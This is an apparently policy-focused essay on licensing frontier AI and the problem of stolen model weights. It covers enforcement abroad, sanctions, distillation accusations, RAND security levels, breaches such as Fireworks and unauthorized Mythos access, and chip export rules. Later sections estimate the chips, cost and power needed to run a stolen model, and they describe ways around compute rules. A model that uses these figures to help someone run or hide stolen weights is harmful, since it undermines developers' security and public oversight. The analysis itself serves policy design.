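A country can make rules for people abroad more easily than it can enforce them. American trade secret law applies to conduct in another country if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone committed an act in furtherance of the offense in the United States. A hacker in Shenzhen who copies weights from a Californian server meets the last condition. It would be harder to apply the law to someone in Singapore who later buys the file from that hacker, because prosecutors would have to tie the purchase to the copying in California.

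American courts can often enforce their judgments in practice against foreign companies that do business in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed Motorola to recover money that Hytera, a Chinese manufacturer, had made worldwide by selling radios that contained code stolen from Motorola, partly because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. Hytera could not simply ignore the judgment because it wanted to keep selling in the United States. A Chinese AI company that sold American customers access to a stolen model would be in a similar position.

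Individuals who stay at home risk much less. The Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014 for hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) advises against starting with indictments for this reason, whichever law prosecutors use.

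An indictment still makes foreign travel risky. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, went to Belgium in 2018 expecting to meet an engineer from GE Aviation. Belgium arrested and extradited him, and in 2022 an American judge sentenced him to 20 years for conspiring to steal trade secrets. So the United States can sometimes imprison even a foreign intelligence officer, if he makes a mistake. But his conviction did not subject China's intelligence service to American rules, and it would not have removed stolen files from the service's computers.

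A foreign government has the most freedom to ignore a license. International law gives states immunity from one another's courts for most official acts, and no American agency can inspect a data center in another country without that country's consent. A government can also share the benefits of stolen weights with a company and then refuse to investigate it. In 2021, China adopted a law that lets Chinese companies sue organizations that help carry out foreign sanctions against them. A firm with customers in both the United States and China may therefore break one country's law by obeying the other's.

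### Blacklists and sanctions

Because Washington usually can't punish a foreign holder in court, it puts pressure on the holder's trading partners. The mildest widely used tool is BIS's Entity List. Suppliers need a license to send a listed company anything covered by the export regulations, and BIS often presumes it will refuse one. Listing a company takes much less proof than a jury would need. Just Security notes that officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy.

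Listing a company is also a weaker measure than it sounds. Just Security points out that a listing alone does not stop Chinese developers from renting American computing power through intermediaries or carrying training data to data centers in Southeast Asia, and they have done both. Listed firms have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. BIS wrote a rule that would automatically cover companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

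Being on the BIS Entity List has made work harder for Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, but has not stopped it. BIS added the company in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu released a new model, GLM-5.4, in November 2026. The company has also worked with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.

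Financial sanctions are stronger. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare a national emergency over a threat from abroad and prohibit transactions involving foreign countries or nationals. Blocking sanctions, the most severe form, freeze the target's American property and forbid Americans to deal with the target. Foreign banks and cloud providers often comply too, because they fear being sanctioned themselves. A Chinese company that might ignore an American court could still care very much about access to dollars.

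LawAI explains that Congress exempted "information" and "informational materials" from the emergency law, and it is unclear whether a transfer of weights falls within the exemption. A president could avoid the question by sanctioning the company instead of prohibiting the transfer of a particular file.

Just Security recommends increasing the pressure in steps. The government would first put the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on the Entity List. It would then prohibit American cloud providers from supplying them with computing power for training, and sanction the individual engineers and the operators of the fake accounts. It would impose full blocking sanctions only if the companies continued. Each step would have conditions for lifting it, such as a verifiable commitment to stop, because the aim is to change the companies' behavior.

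Each of these measures invites retaliation. The same article names control of critical minerals as China's most serious option, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved the blacklisting but that the administration was delaying it to avoid friction with Beijing.

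### What followed when officials named six companies

Distillation gives some evidence of what happens after the United States identifies foreign takers. It differs from weight theft, as explained earlier, but the people responsible, like the foreign company in premise (2), are known and out of reach. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. The White House complained publicly in April, in a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reports that the State Department also warned other countries in a cable naming the three companies.

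The NSA, the FBI and CISA issued their warning on September 8 in a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which the NSA (2026) announced the same day. The advisory names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies specified which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

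Moonshot rejects part of this account. It told Chinese media in July that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. No court has tested the accusations in the agencies' advisory.

The main measures reported between the advisory and early December fall on other companies:

| When (2026) | Measure | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September | Anthropic and OpenAI report detecting and disrupting distillation | The American developers |
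| November 19 | BIS requires licenses for certain overseas data centers that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China | The data centers' operators |
| November | BIS puts Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, over suspected diversion of chips to China | Suppliers of controlled goods |
| December 1 | BIS says that some operators already providing such services need permission by February 17, 2027, to continue | The data centers' operators |

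VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) covers the two BIS licensing measures, and Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* covers the blacklisting. BIS took all three measures to restrict access to American chips, not to punish distillation. As far as public reporting shows, the government had not sanctioned, indicted or blacklisted any of the six companies for distillation by early December. It imposed its October sanctions over the Linwei Ding case after a jury had heard the evidence.

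Yet the companies were under pressure. According to a Reuters story in The Business Times, based on unnamed sources, Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. It was trying to rent more in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

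Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation and restricting computing power affect different stages of model development. Blocking distillation takes effect sooner because it slows the later training that improves an existing model. Restricting computing power slows the very large initial training runs that new flagship models need.

This is better evidence for indirect reach than for the power of courts. American officials identified the companies and still relied on developers and data center operators to slow them down. The same methods would probably work less well against weight theft, because a company with stolen weights doesn't need the developer's servers, only computers to run them. The delays are also forecasts by a few insiders, and the companies had other reasons to be late.

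### What an international agreement would need

The United States can't bind a laboratory in Beijing with a license, but China can. China already licenses some exports of technology, and in October 2026 it proposed to extend the system to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes 40 additions to China's list of controlled technologies, most of them concerning AI. Exports of 14 would be banned, and exports of the other 26 would require a license. Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately, while officials considered comments on the draft. The rules are meant to protect Chinese technology, and China has not offered to police stolen American models. But the proposal makes it harder to argue that China could not license AI companies if it wanted to.

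Several published proposals would have each government regulate its own developers under a common standard. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues suggested an international organization to certify countries that properly license or otherwise regulate their own AI companies, much as aviation's international body audits how well states oversee their airlines. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries chips.

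Certification is attractive because American authorities would not have to prosecute people in China. But it would not automatically deal with theft, because a standard written for developers could leave each member with the same gap as the American bills. To close it, members would also have to make unauthorized possession of covered weights an offense and agree on which weights are covered.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979, is a precedent for an AI agreement. It requires members to criminalize the theft of nuclear material and certain kinds of unlawful possession. The American possession offense described earlier implements the treaty. A member that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors. The same requirement in an AI agreement would help most against criminals who move between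 countries, because no government has much reason to protect them.

Governments would be harder to bind. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets over computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. The agreement also left out spying for national security, which both countries practice, and a frontier model has both commercial and military uses. A similar agreement on model weights would still allow governments to steal them for military use, the kind of theft that worries American officials most.

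Members would also need a way to check each other's compliance, since satellites cannot detect a stolen file. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, proposed a stricter treaty in November 2025 under which states would monitor computers instead of files. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and require states to register and monitor any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a thief would need a larger cluster to run a model of several terabytes at full size in the usual way. Rounding the weights could shrink the model enough to fit on fewer chips.

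Inspectors who found a suspicious model would still have to show whose it was by comparing it with the original. The United States would have to let a foreign or international expert examine its most closely guarded weights, or have its own experts do the comparison and rely on others to believe them. None of the usual precedents fully solves this problem. Nuclear inspectors, for example, can measure uranium without learning how to build a bomb from it, but an outside expert making this comparison would see the weights themselves.

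Finally, countries need a reason to join a ban on stolen weights. The ban would mostly benefit the country whose weights are worth stealing, and China would gain less from it because Chinese developers have published many of their own best models. Trager and colleagues would tie membership to trade and chips, which China wants. The United States would then have to sell China chips it is now trying to withhold, in exchange for promises it would struggle to verify.

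## Security against theft as a condition of the license

Courts, sanctions and treaties deal with people who already have the stolen weights. The main reply to the objection is that licensing can help prevent the theft, because the state can refuse or withdraw a developer's license unless the developer guards its weights properly. This condition cannot make weights more secure than the developer is able to make them, and it does nothing about copies already stolen.

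### Why a release license comes too late

Anderljung and colleagues, and later Salvador, argued that the risk of theft is a reason to license the development of a model as well as its release. A developer saves copies of the weights throughout training, and the last copy is the finished model. The company then tests it, trains it further and often uses it internally for weeks or months before release. If regulators first check security when the developer applies to release the model, the weights may already have been stolen.

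Some defenses also take years to build. The strongest ones RAND describes affect a data center's layout and hardware, and RAND's researchers thought the most advanced might take about five years to develop and install. A developer couldn't add them during the 90-day review in the 2024 Senate bill. This is a reason to set security terms before training starts, and perhaps for the data center itself, as Microsoft and Smith proposed.

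Officials who license a model before it is trained would have to decide how much protection it needs without knowing what it will be able to do. An inspector can check who has access to a server at that stage, but the right level of security depends on the model's capabilities. A license could set a minimum at the start and require more if tests during training reveal a dangerous ability.

### RAND's five security levels

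"Protect the weights" is too vague to put in a license, because the right defenses depend on the attacker. The RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single attack. It matches each class with a security level at which a system should usually stop those attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources behind one attack | Independent layers of security |
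| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but start with some access | 2 |
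| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, and the help of a state | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, and methods years ahead of public knowledge | 8 |

The lower levels mostly consist of ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. At level 2 a developer keeps its weights only on servers, requires strong logins and hires outsiders to test its defenses. Level 3 adds protection against the company's own staff. Few people can open the weights, and those who work with the model do so through software that makes copying difficult. At level 4 the developer builds the most important rules into hardware instead of relying on ordinary software to enforce them, and these include physical limits on how fast data can leave the system.

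Nevo and colleagues identified about 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, and in most cases being vulnerable to just one is enough for the weights to be stolen. A license therefore shouldn't let a company offset a gap in one kind of defense with a high score in another. Excellent network security, for example, won't stop a bribed technician from walking out with a disk.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, described level 5, the highest of its security levels, as "currently not possible". The level 5 benchmark keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. Those copies have to accept requests over the internet, and protecting them from a determined state would take equipment that nobody had yet developed and that would probably require help from national security agencies to develop.

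The experts interviewed agreed closely about levels 1 and 2 but not about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a company could secure its weights without limiting access to a few dozen people.

Nevo and colleagues say the levels are not a standard or a compliance regime, so a regulator couldn't simply copy them into a license. Others have started writing a standard based on them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft, sets out data center requirements for the top level.

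If the 2024 assessment still holds, a license that required level 5 would amount to a ban on selling frontier models online. Level 3 is a realistic requirement and would deal with two of the holders listed earlier, the criminal group and the departing employee. Level 4 would go some way against a third, the foreign intelligence service. RAND's researchers estimate that leading cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind level 4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind it is not expected to stop. A state could still steal a model guarded at level 4, but it would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to do it.

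A thief could instead take the methods used to develop the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to obtain such methods, and they propose a parallel set of five security levels for protecting them because an employee can reveal some methods in a brief conversation. A license condition that covers only the weights would not prevent this kind of theft, although the thief would still have to pay for training.

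### Where developers say they stand

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it put into effect a security standard it calls ASL-3. The standard is meant to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and most other attackers from stealing weights, but not a state program that targets Anthropic in particular. About a week earlier, the company had narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process the weights. The narrowed standard is close to RAND's level 3 but lacks its full protection against insiders.

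Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in February 2025, matches RAND's security levels to particular dangerous capabilities but offers them as recommendations for the whole industry. The company argued that one developer's precautions are worth much less if its competitors don't take them too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised that April, requires stronger security for models above a certain capability level and describes the controls in its own terms rather than RAND's. None of the three companies claimed in these documents that it could stop a leading state's top-priority operation.

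Outsiders can check very little of a developer's security. Nevo and colleagues accept that companies can't responsibly publish the details of their defenses, since attackers would read them too. Based on interviews, they reported in 2024 that developers had not yet fully implemented measures they could mostly adopt within about a year, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and running programs to detect disloyal staff.

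In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights that the research organization FAR.AI published some time after RAND's study, the speaker said that researchers at AI companies still sometimes kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. The speaker expected this practice, which Level 2 already forbids, to decline. Neither the talk nor the interviews identify the companies that fell short, so customers and senators can't tell which developers are careful.

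A licensing agency could inspect developers' defenses against theft in confidence. It could also address Google DeepMind's complaint about competitors by holding all developers to the same minimum security standard.

### The record of thefts and attempts

As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly documented, only the leaks that RAND counted. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models. In both cases the developer itself had given the weights to outsiders.

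On September 30, 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access the companies' model weights, and for details of their defenses. Khanna warned that a single theft could wipe out the American lead in AI.

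The companies did not immediately comment to Reuters. Khanna could only ask, because members of the minority cannot demand documents. The Democrats will control the House from January, and if the House keeps the select committee, a Democratic chair could issue subpoenas.

About six weeks after the letters, there was a case that involved model weights, though not those of a leading developer. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had discovered on October 6 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the company at first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On November 9, after outside investigators examined the breach, it said the attacker had reached passwords, access keys, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited number of accounts.

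A second breach occurred on October 24 through a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

### Few thefts, or few detected

The lack of documented thefts might mean that thieves have rarely succeeded, or that successful thefts went unnoticed or were not made public.

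Criminals seem to have had little reason to steal weights, because they would have to find and pay for computers to run them. When they steal access to a company's AI services, the victim pays for the computers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks connected its breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal such access and resell it. Security researchers at Google saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day.

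Chinese companies can also use distillation, which is easier than stealing weights. In November 2026, a joint congressional report on Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. None of its five headline findings mentions stolen weights. The September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA was also about distillation. If officials had strong evidence that a Chinese company was selling a stolen model, they had good opportunities to mention it in these documents. They may have had reasons not to, and the House report has a classified annex.

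There is good evidence that detection is poor, especially when the attackers are states. Many of the national security experts Nevo and colleagues interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most such intruders go undiscovered for years. In early 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology, though not its weights. OpenAI told its staff, but the public found out only when the New York Times reported the breach in July 2024.

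The Fireworks case also shows that "no evidence of access" means little in the first days after a breach. Uber, one of the affected companies, had given Fireworks access to some of its data. According to David, Uber's alerts never went off because the intruder used valid credentials. Uber heard about the breach from its vendor two days later.

The more likely a theft is to become public, the more strongly a lack of known thefts suggests that none has happened. Suppose thieves had stolen weights three times. If each theft had a 90 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that all three stayed secret would be one in a thousand. If each had a 20 percent chance, it would be about one in two.

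The first figure might suit thieves who post a model online or sell access to it, and the silence is good evidence that this hasn't happened to a leading closed model. The second might suit an intelligence service that runs the model in its own building, but the silence is almost no evidence about that kind of theft. Honest answers to Khanna would help only partly, because companies can report only the attempts they detected, though a company that had caught many serious attempts would at least have shown that its detection works.

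### The Mythos case and the developer's vendors

In April 2026, unauthorized users gained access to an Anthropic model without stealing its weights. Anthropic had announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7 and limited it to a dozen launch partners and around 40 other organizations because of its hacking abilities. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that a small group from a private online chat began using it the same day. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, after members of the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration.

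The group that used Anthropic's model Mythos had guessed its online address from how Anthropic had named other models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the guess drew on information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that helps developers train models. The title is misleading because the group leaked nothing. They used the model, which stayed on somebody else's servers, apparently out of curiosity.

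Anthropic said it was investigating access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic could in principle close the route once it knew about the access. But the users had been active for two weeks, and the company's statement referred to "a report" of the access, which suggests it may have learned of it from journalists.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies and that something like this "was bound to happen". His worry about the number of people is harder to dismiss than his claim that if a chat group had got in, China already had. That claim doesn't follow, because a group with a member inside a contractor has an advantage that a foreign service would first have to acquire, although foreign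 services do recruit contractors.

A license that required Anthropic to protect its weights would not have covered this incident, because the weights were never exposed. The condition would have to extend to access to restricted models and specify what happens when the weak point is a vendor, which is not a licensee and has made no commitments to the agency.

Other industries already have rules for outside vendors. An American airline that sends its planes to an outside repair shop remains responsible for their airworthiness. Banking regulators can also examine the outside companies that perform certain services for a bank, much as if the bank had done the work itself. An AI law could do both, making the developer responsible for its vendors and letting inspectors visit any vendor that holds weights or can open a restricted model. RAND's benchmarks already cover suppliers. Level 2 requires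 a review of their security, and level 3 requires them to be about as secure as the developer.

The rule would also have to cover vendors' own suppliers. In the second Fireworks breach, the intruder got in through a cloud provider that Fireworks used, so a Fireworks customer was exposed by a company with which it may never have signed a contract. The simplest precaution is to give fewer outsiders access, as Lindner recommended. For Mythos, that would have meant fewer partners could use the model to repair their software before attackers got similar tools, which was why Anthropic was sharing it.

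### Security duties that exist without a license

Congress has not yet required developers to protect their model weights, though a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to do so. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that bear on weight security, but none requires developers to obtain a license.

| Law | Security duty | When a developer must report a theft | Largest penalty | Can officials stop a release? |
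| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Within 15 days, but only if it leads to death or injury | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Within 72 hours, if it counts as a safety incident | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat | No |
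| EU AI Act and its code of practice (2025) | Adequate protection for the model and the buildings and equipment it depends on | Within 5 days of learning of it, under the code | 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | Yes, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model |

The California law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It lets these developers decide how strong their security should be. A company could comply by writing a modest framework and following it, but could be fined for promising more than it did. The rule requiring developers to report thefts that cause injury would do little to make thefts known. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it discreetly, nobody would be able to link it to an injury, and the developer would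 have nothing to report under that rule.

The EU rules come closest to a security condition. The AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories have to name the attackers their security is meant to stop, which must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The code drops the security duty for a model less capable than one that anybody can already download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

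Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can ask a company to withdraw a model from the market. A European release license would add a check before a model goes on the market. Now a company with poor security can start selling a model, and the Commission has to discover the problem afterward.

### What the threat of losing a license would add

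Fining developers after a theft gives them little reason to prevent one. Suppose better defenses would cost a company $100 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a theft from 5 percent to 1 percent. If a theft would cost the company $500 million in lost business, the defenses would save it only $20 million a year on average, so it wouldn't buy them. If the stolen model would also do $10 billion worth of harm to other people, the defenses would be worth $420 million a year to the company and the public combined. A $1 million fine for each theft would add at most $40,000 a year to what the defenses save the company.

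A much larger fine, or liability for the full harm, could in theory close the gap. But someone would have to discover the theft and show that the harm came from the stolen copy. If only half of thefts were discovered, the penalty would have to be $20 billion for the company to take the $10 billion of harm fully into account, and the company might go bankrupt instead of paying. A license condition avoids this problem because inspectors can check the company's defenses whether or not a theft has occurred.

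Suspending a license could also cost a developer far more than the maximum fine under California law. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would lose about $27 million a day if it had to stop selling its models. But officials might never dare to suspend a license, because hospitals, banks and government departments would lose the service along with everyone else, as Anthropic's customers did for 18 days in June.

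A more believable threat would be to withhold permission for the developer's next training run until it had fixed its security. Existing customers would keep their service, and the developer would take the threat seriously because its competitors would move ahead. This is another argument for licensing development, since an agency that licensed only releases could not withhold permission to train.

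The United States has run a similar program for chemical plants. Starting in 2007, the Department of Homeland Security required plants that had dangerous chemicals and that it judged to be at high risk to submit security plans. It reviewed the plans, inspected the sites and could order plants to shut down if they did not comply. The requirements varied with the danger, as RAND's levels do. The program was not called a license, and Congress let it lapse in July 2023.

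Six months later, hackers broke into the online system where the plants had filed their plans. CISA, which had run the program, found no evidence that they had taken anything but warned the plants that intruders might have seen the plans. An AI licensing agency would hold similar documents about a few companies that foreign intelligence services already want to steal from. Its inspectors could read the plans at the developers' offices without taking copies, though that would make it harder to compare one company's defenses with another's.

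## Licensing the computers a stolen model runs on

A license's security requirements have failed once someone has copied the weights, but the thief still needs computers to run the model. Some supporters of licensing would therefore regulate AI chips as well as AI developers. Regulators could enforce such a law without finding the thief or taking them to court, because it would apply to the companies that make, sell and rent out the chips.

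Chips are easier to control than files. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas a chip is a physical object. A few companies also dominate the supply. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them need not cover phones and laptops.

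### Four ways to control computing power

A government could license data centers, as Microsoft and Smith proposed, but the United States would need a new law to do so. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), BIS has few tools for restricting remote use of data centers inside the country. Selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

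A know-your-customer rule is lighter than a license. It lets anyone run a data center but requires them to find out who their customers are, much as a bank must before it opens an account. The hardware part of the Romney framework took this approach, especially with foreign customers.

Licensing chip exports is the method the United States uses on a large scale. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could still rent them in a neighboring country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips.

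BIS closed part of this route in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that if a data center starts serving such companies later, its operator needs a license, even if it had no part in the original sale. The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company.

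The rule also includes a know-your-customer duty. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects sellers to keep records of how a data center checks its customers and who ultimately owns them. If the data center won't provide this information, the seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping.

The same rule formally deleted the Biden administration's export classification for model weights, which, unlike the computers, now have no standing license requirement.

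The last method, which O'Gara and colleagues call *offline licensing*, would make a chip work only while it has a valid cryptographic license. A regulator or the manufacturer would use a secret digital key to sign a short message allowing one particular chip to perform a certain number of operations. The chip would check the signature, count its operations, and stop at the limit until the owner loaded a new message. The owner could bring the message on a memory stick, so the chip would never need an internet connection.

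Offline licensing could disable a chip months after it was smuggled, which no export license can do. But it would work only on chips built with the mechanism, and data centers already have millions without it. The chip must also withstand tampering by an owner who opens it up to reset the counter, and O'Gara and colleagues treat protection against a well-resourced state as an unsolved problem. The signing key would also be a small file worth stealing. And the license check doesn't identify whose model the chip is running, so a thief with a plausible business could apply for renewals like anyone else.

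O'Gara and colleagues also discuss limiting how many chips can connect to one another, because training a frontier model requires very large connected clusters. A limit of 256 connected chips, for example, would prevent frontier training as companies now do it but would hardly hinder someone with a stolen model, because running a finished model doesn't require such large clusters.

### How many chips a stolen model needs

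A stolen model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at one byte each, would take up about a terabyte. To answer at a useful speed, the chips running it have to hold all of it in their own fast memory, with some space left for the text they are working on.

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A standard server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes, so the thief needs two servers. The H100's successor, the H200, has 141 gigabytes, and one server with eight of them is just big enough. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would let the model fit on a single H100 server but would reduce its quality somewhat.

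The two H100 servers would draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, which a small commercial building can supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists several alleged smuggling cases in which H100s had an official price of about $25,000 each, and notes that black-market prices could be one and a half to two times as high. Sixteen chips would cost $400,000 at the official price and $600,000 to $800,000 on the black market. Both totals are below the roughly $1 million that RAND assumed a criminal syndicate might spend on a single theft.

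Renting is cheaper to begin with. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, 16 cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month.

The number of chips needed to run thousands of copies depends on what counts as a copy. Chips process many requests together, so one loaded model can work on dozens of tasks at a time. If each loaded model handled 40 tasks and needed 16 H100s, a thief who wanted 5,000 tasks in progress at once would need 125 loaded models, or 2,000 H100s. Loading a separate model for each task would take 80,000 H100s and about 100 megawatts.

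| Amount of computing | H100 chips, roughly |
| --- | --- |
| One copy of the trillion-parameter model | 16 |
| Registration under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 treaty proposal | More than 16 |
| License under BIS's November 2026 rule | More than 750 |
| 5,000 tasks at once, at 40 per copy | 2,000 |
| 5,000 copies, each on its own servers | 80,000 |
| Data centers that owners would have had to report under the 2024 Senate bill | 100,000 |
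| Training a frontier model, according to O'Gara and colleagues | Often more than 100,000 |

The BIS figure comes from a threshold of 12 million "total processing performance", the agency's measure of a chip's speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch, which converts this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, enough to fill 94 eight-chip servers. The Senate bill's threshold was 10^20 operations a second, and an H100 performs about 10^15 at the precision commonly used for training.

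Training takes thousands of times as many chips as running one copy, and the gap is even wider if a law counts total operations. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in most of the American bills.

The BIS threshold is much lower than the Senate bill's, but 750 chips could still run 46 copies of the model, enough for more than 1,800 tasks at once at 40 tasks per copy. The strict treaty proposal comes closest to covering a single copy, but a thief with exactly 16 H100s would be just within its limit.

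### Which thieves would be noticeable

Someone who wants a model's help designing a weapon needs to run only one copy, perhaps for a few weeks, while selling a chatbot to millions of people or running automated hacking against thousands of companies takes far more computing power. Rules about computing power are therefore most likely to catch holders of stolen weights who operate on a commercial scale and rent their chips. They might also catch a thief who orders hundreds of servers through a company with no obvious use for them.

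Licensing would work best against the foreign AI company discussed earlier. To run a popular product on a stolen American model, the company would need thousands of chips, and under the November rule a data center outside China would need a license to rent them to it. But whether the rule applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A criminal group in a country that isn't under an arms embargo could rent 2,000 chips without triggering the rule, and a group in Russia, which is under an embargo, could register a company in another country.

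When a departing employee rents two servers under their own name, the provider knows who they are but has no reason to suspect anything. The record would still be useful after the developer discovered the theft, because the police could ask providers whether the suspect was a customer.

A leading foreign state's intelligence service could run a stolen model in the state's own data centers instead of renting servers, and the few servers it used would not stand out among the others. A criminal group that buys two second-hand servers is almost as hard to detect. Compute rules do not affect either unless they cover every server sale, however small.

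### What a cloud provider can tell about a customer's model

A provider that rents out machines knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can also measure power use and network traffic, and from these it can often tell whether a customer is training a large model, since training keeps thousands of chips busy in sync for weeks. Running a model produces a more irregular pattern that follows users' demand.

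None of this reveals whose model it is. Anyone may download open-weight models with around a trillion parameters, and a customer running one would use the same servers in the same way as a thief. The provider might notice a terabyte upload, but lawful customers upload that much every day.

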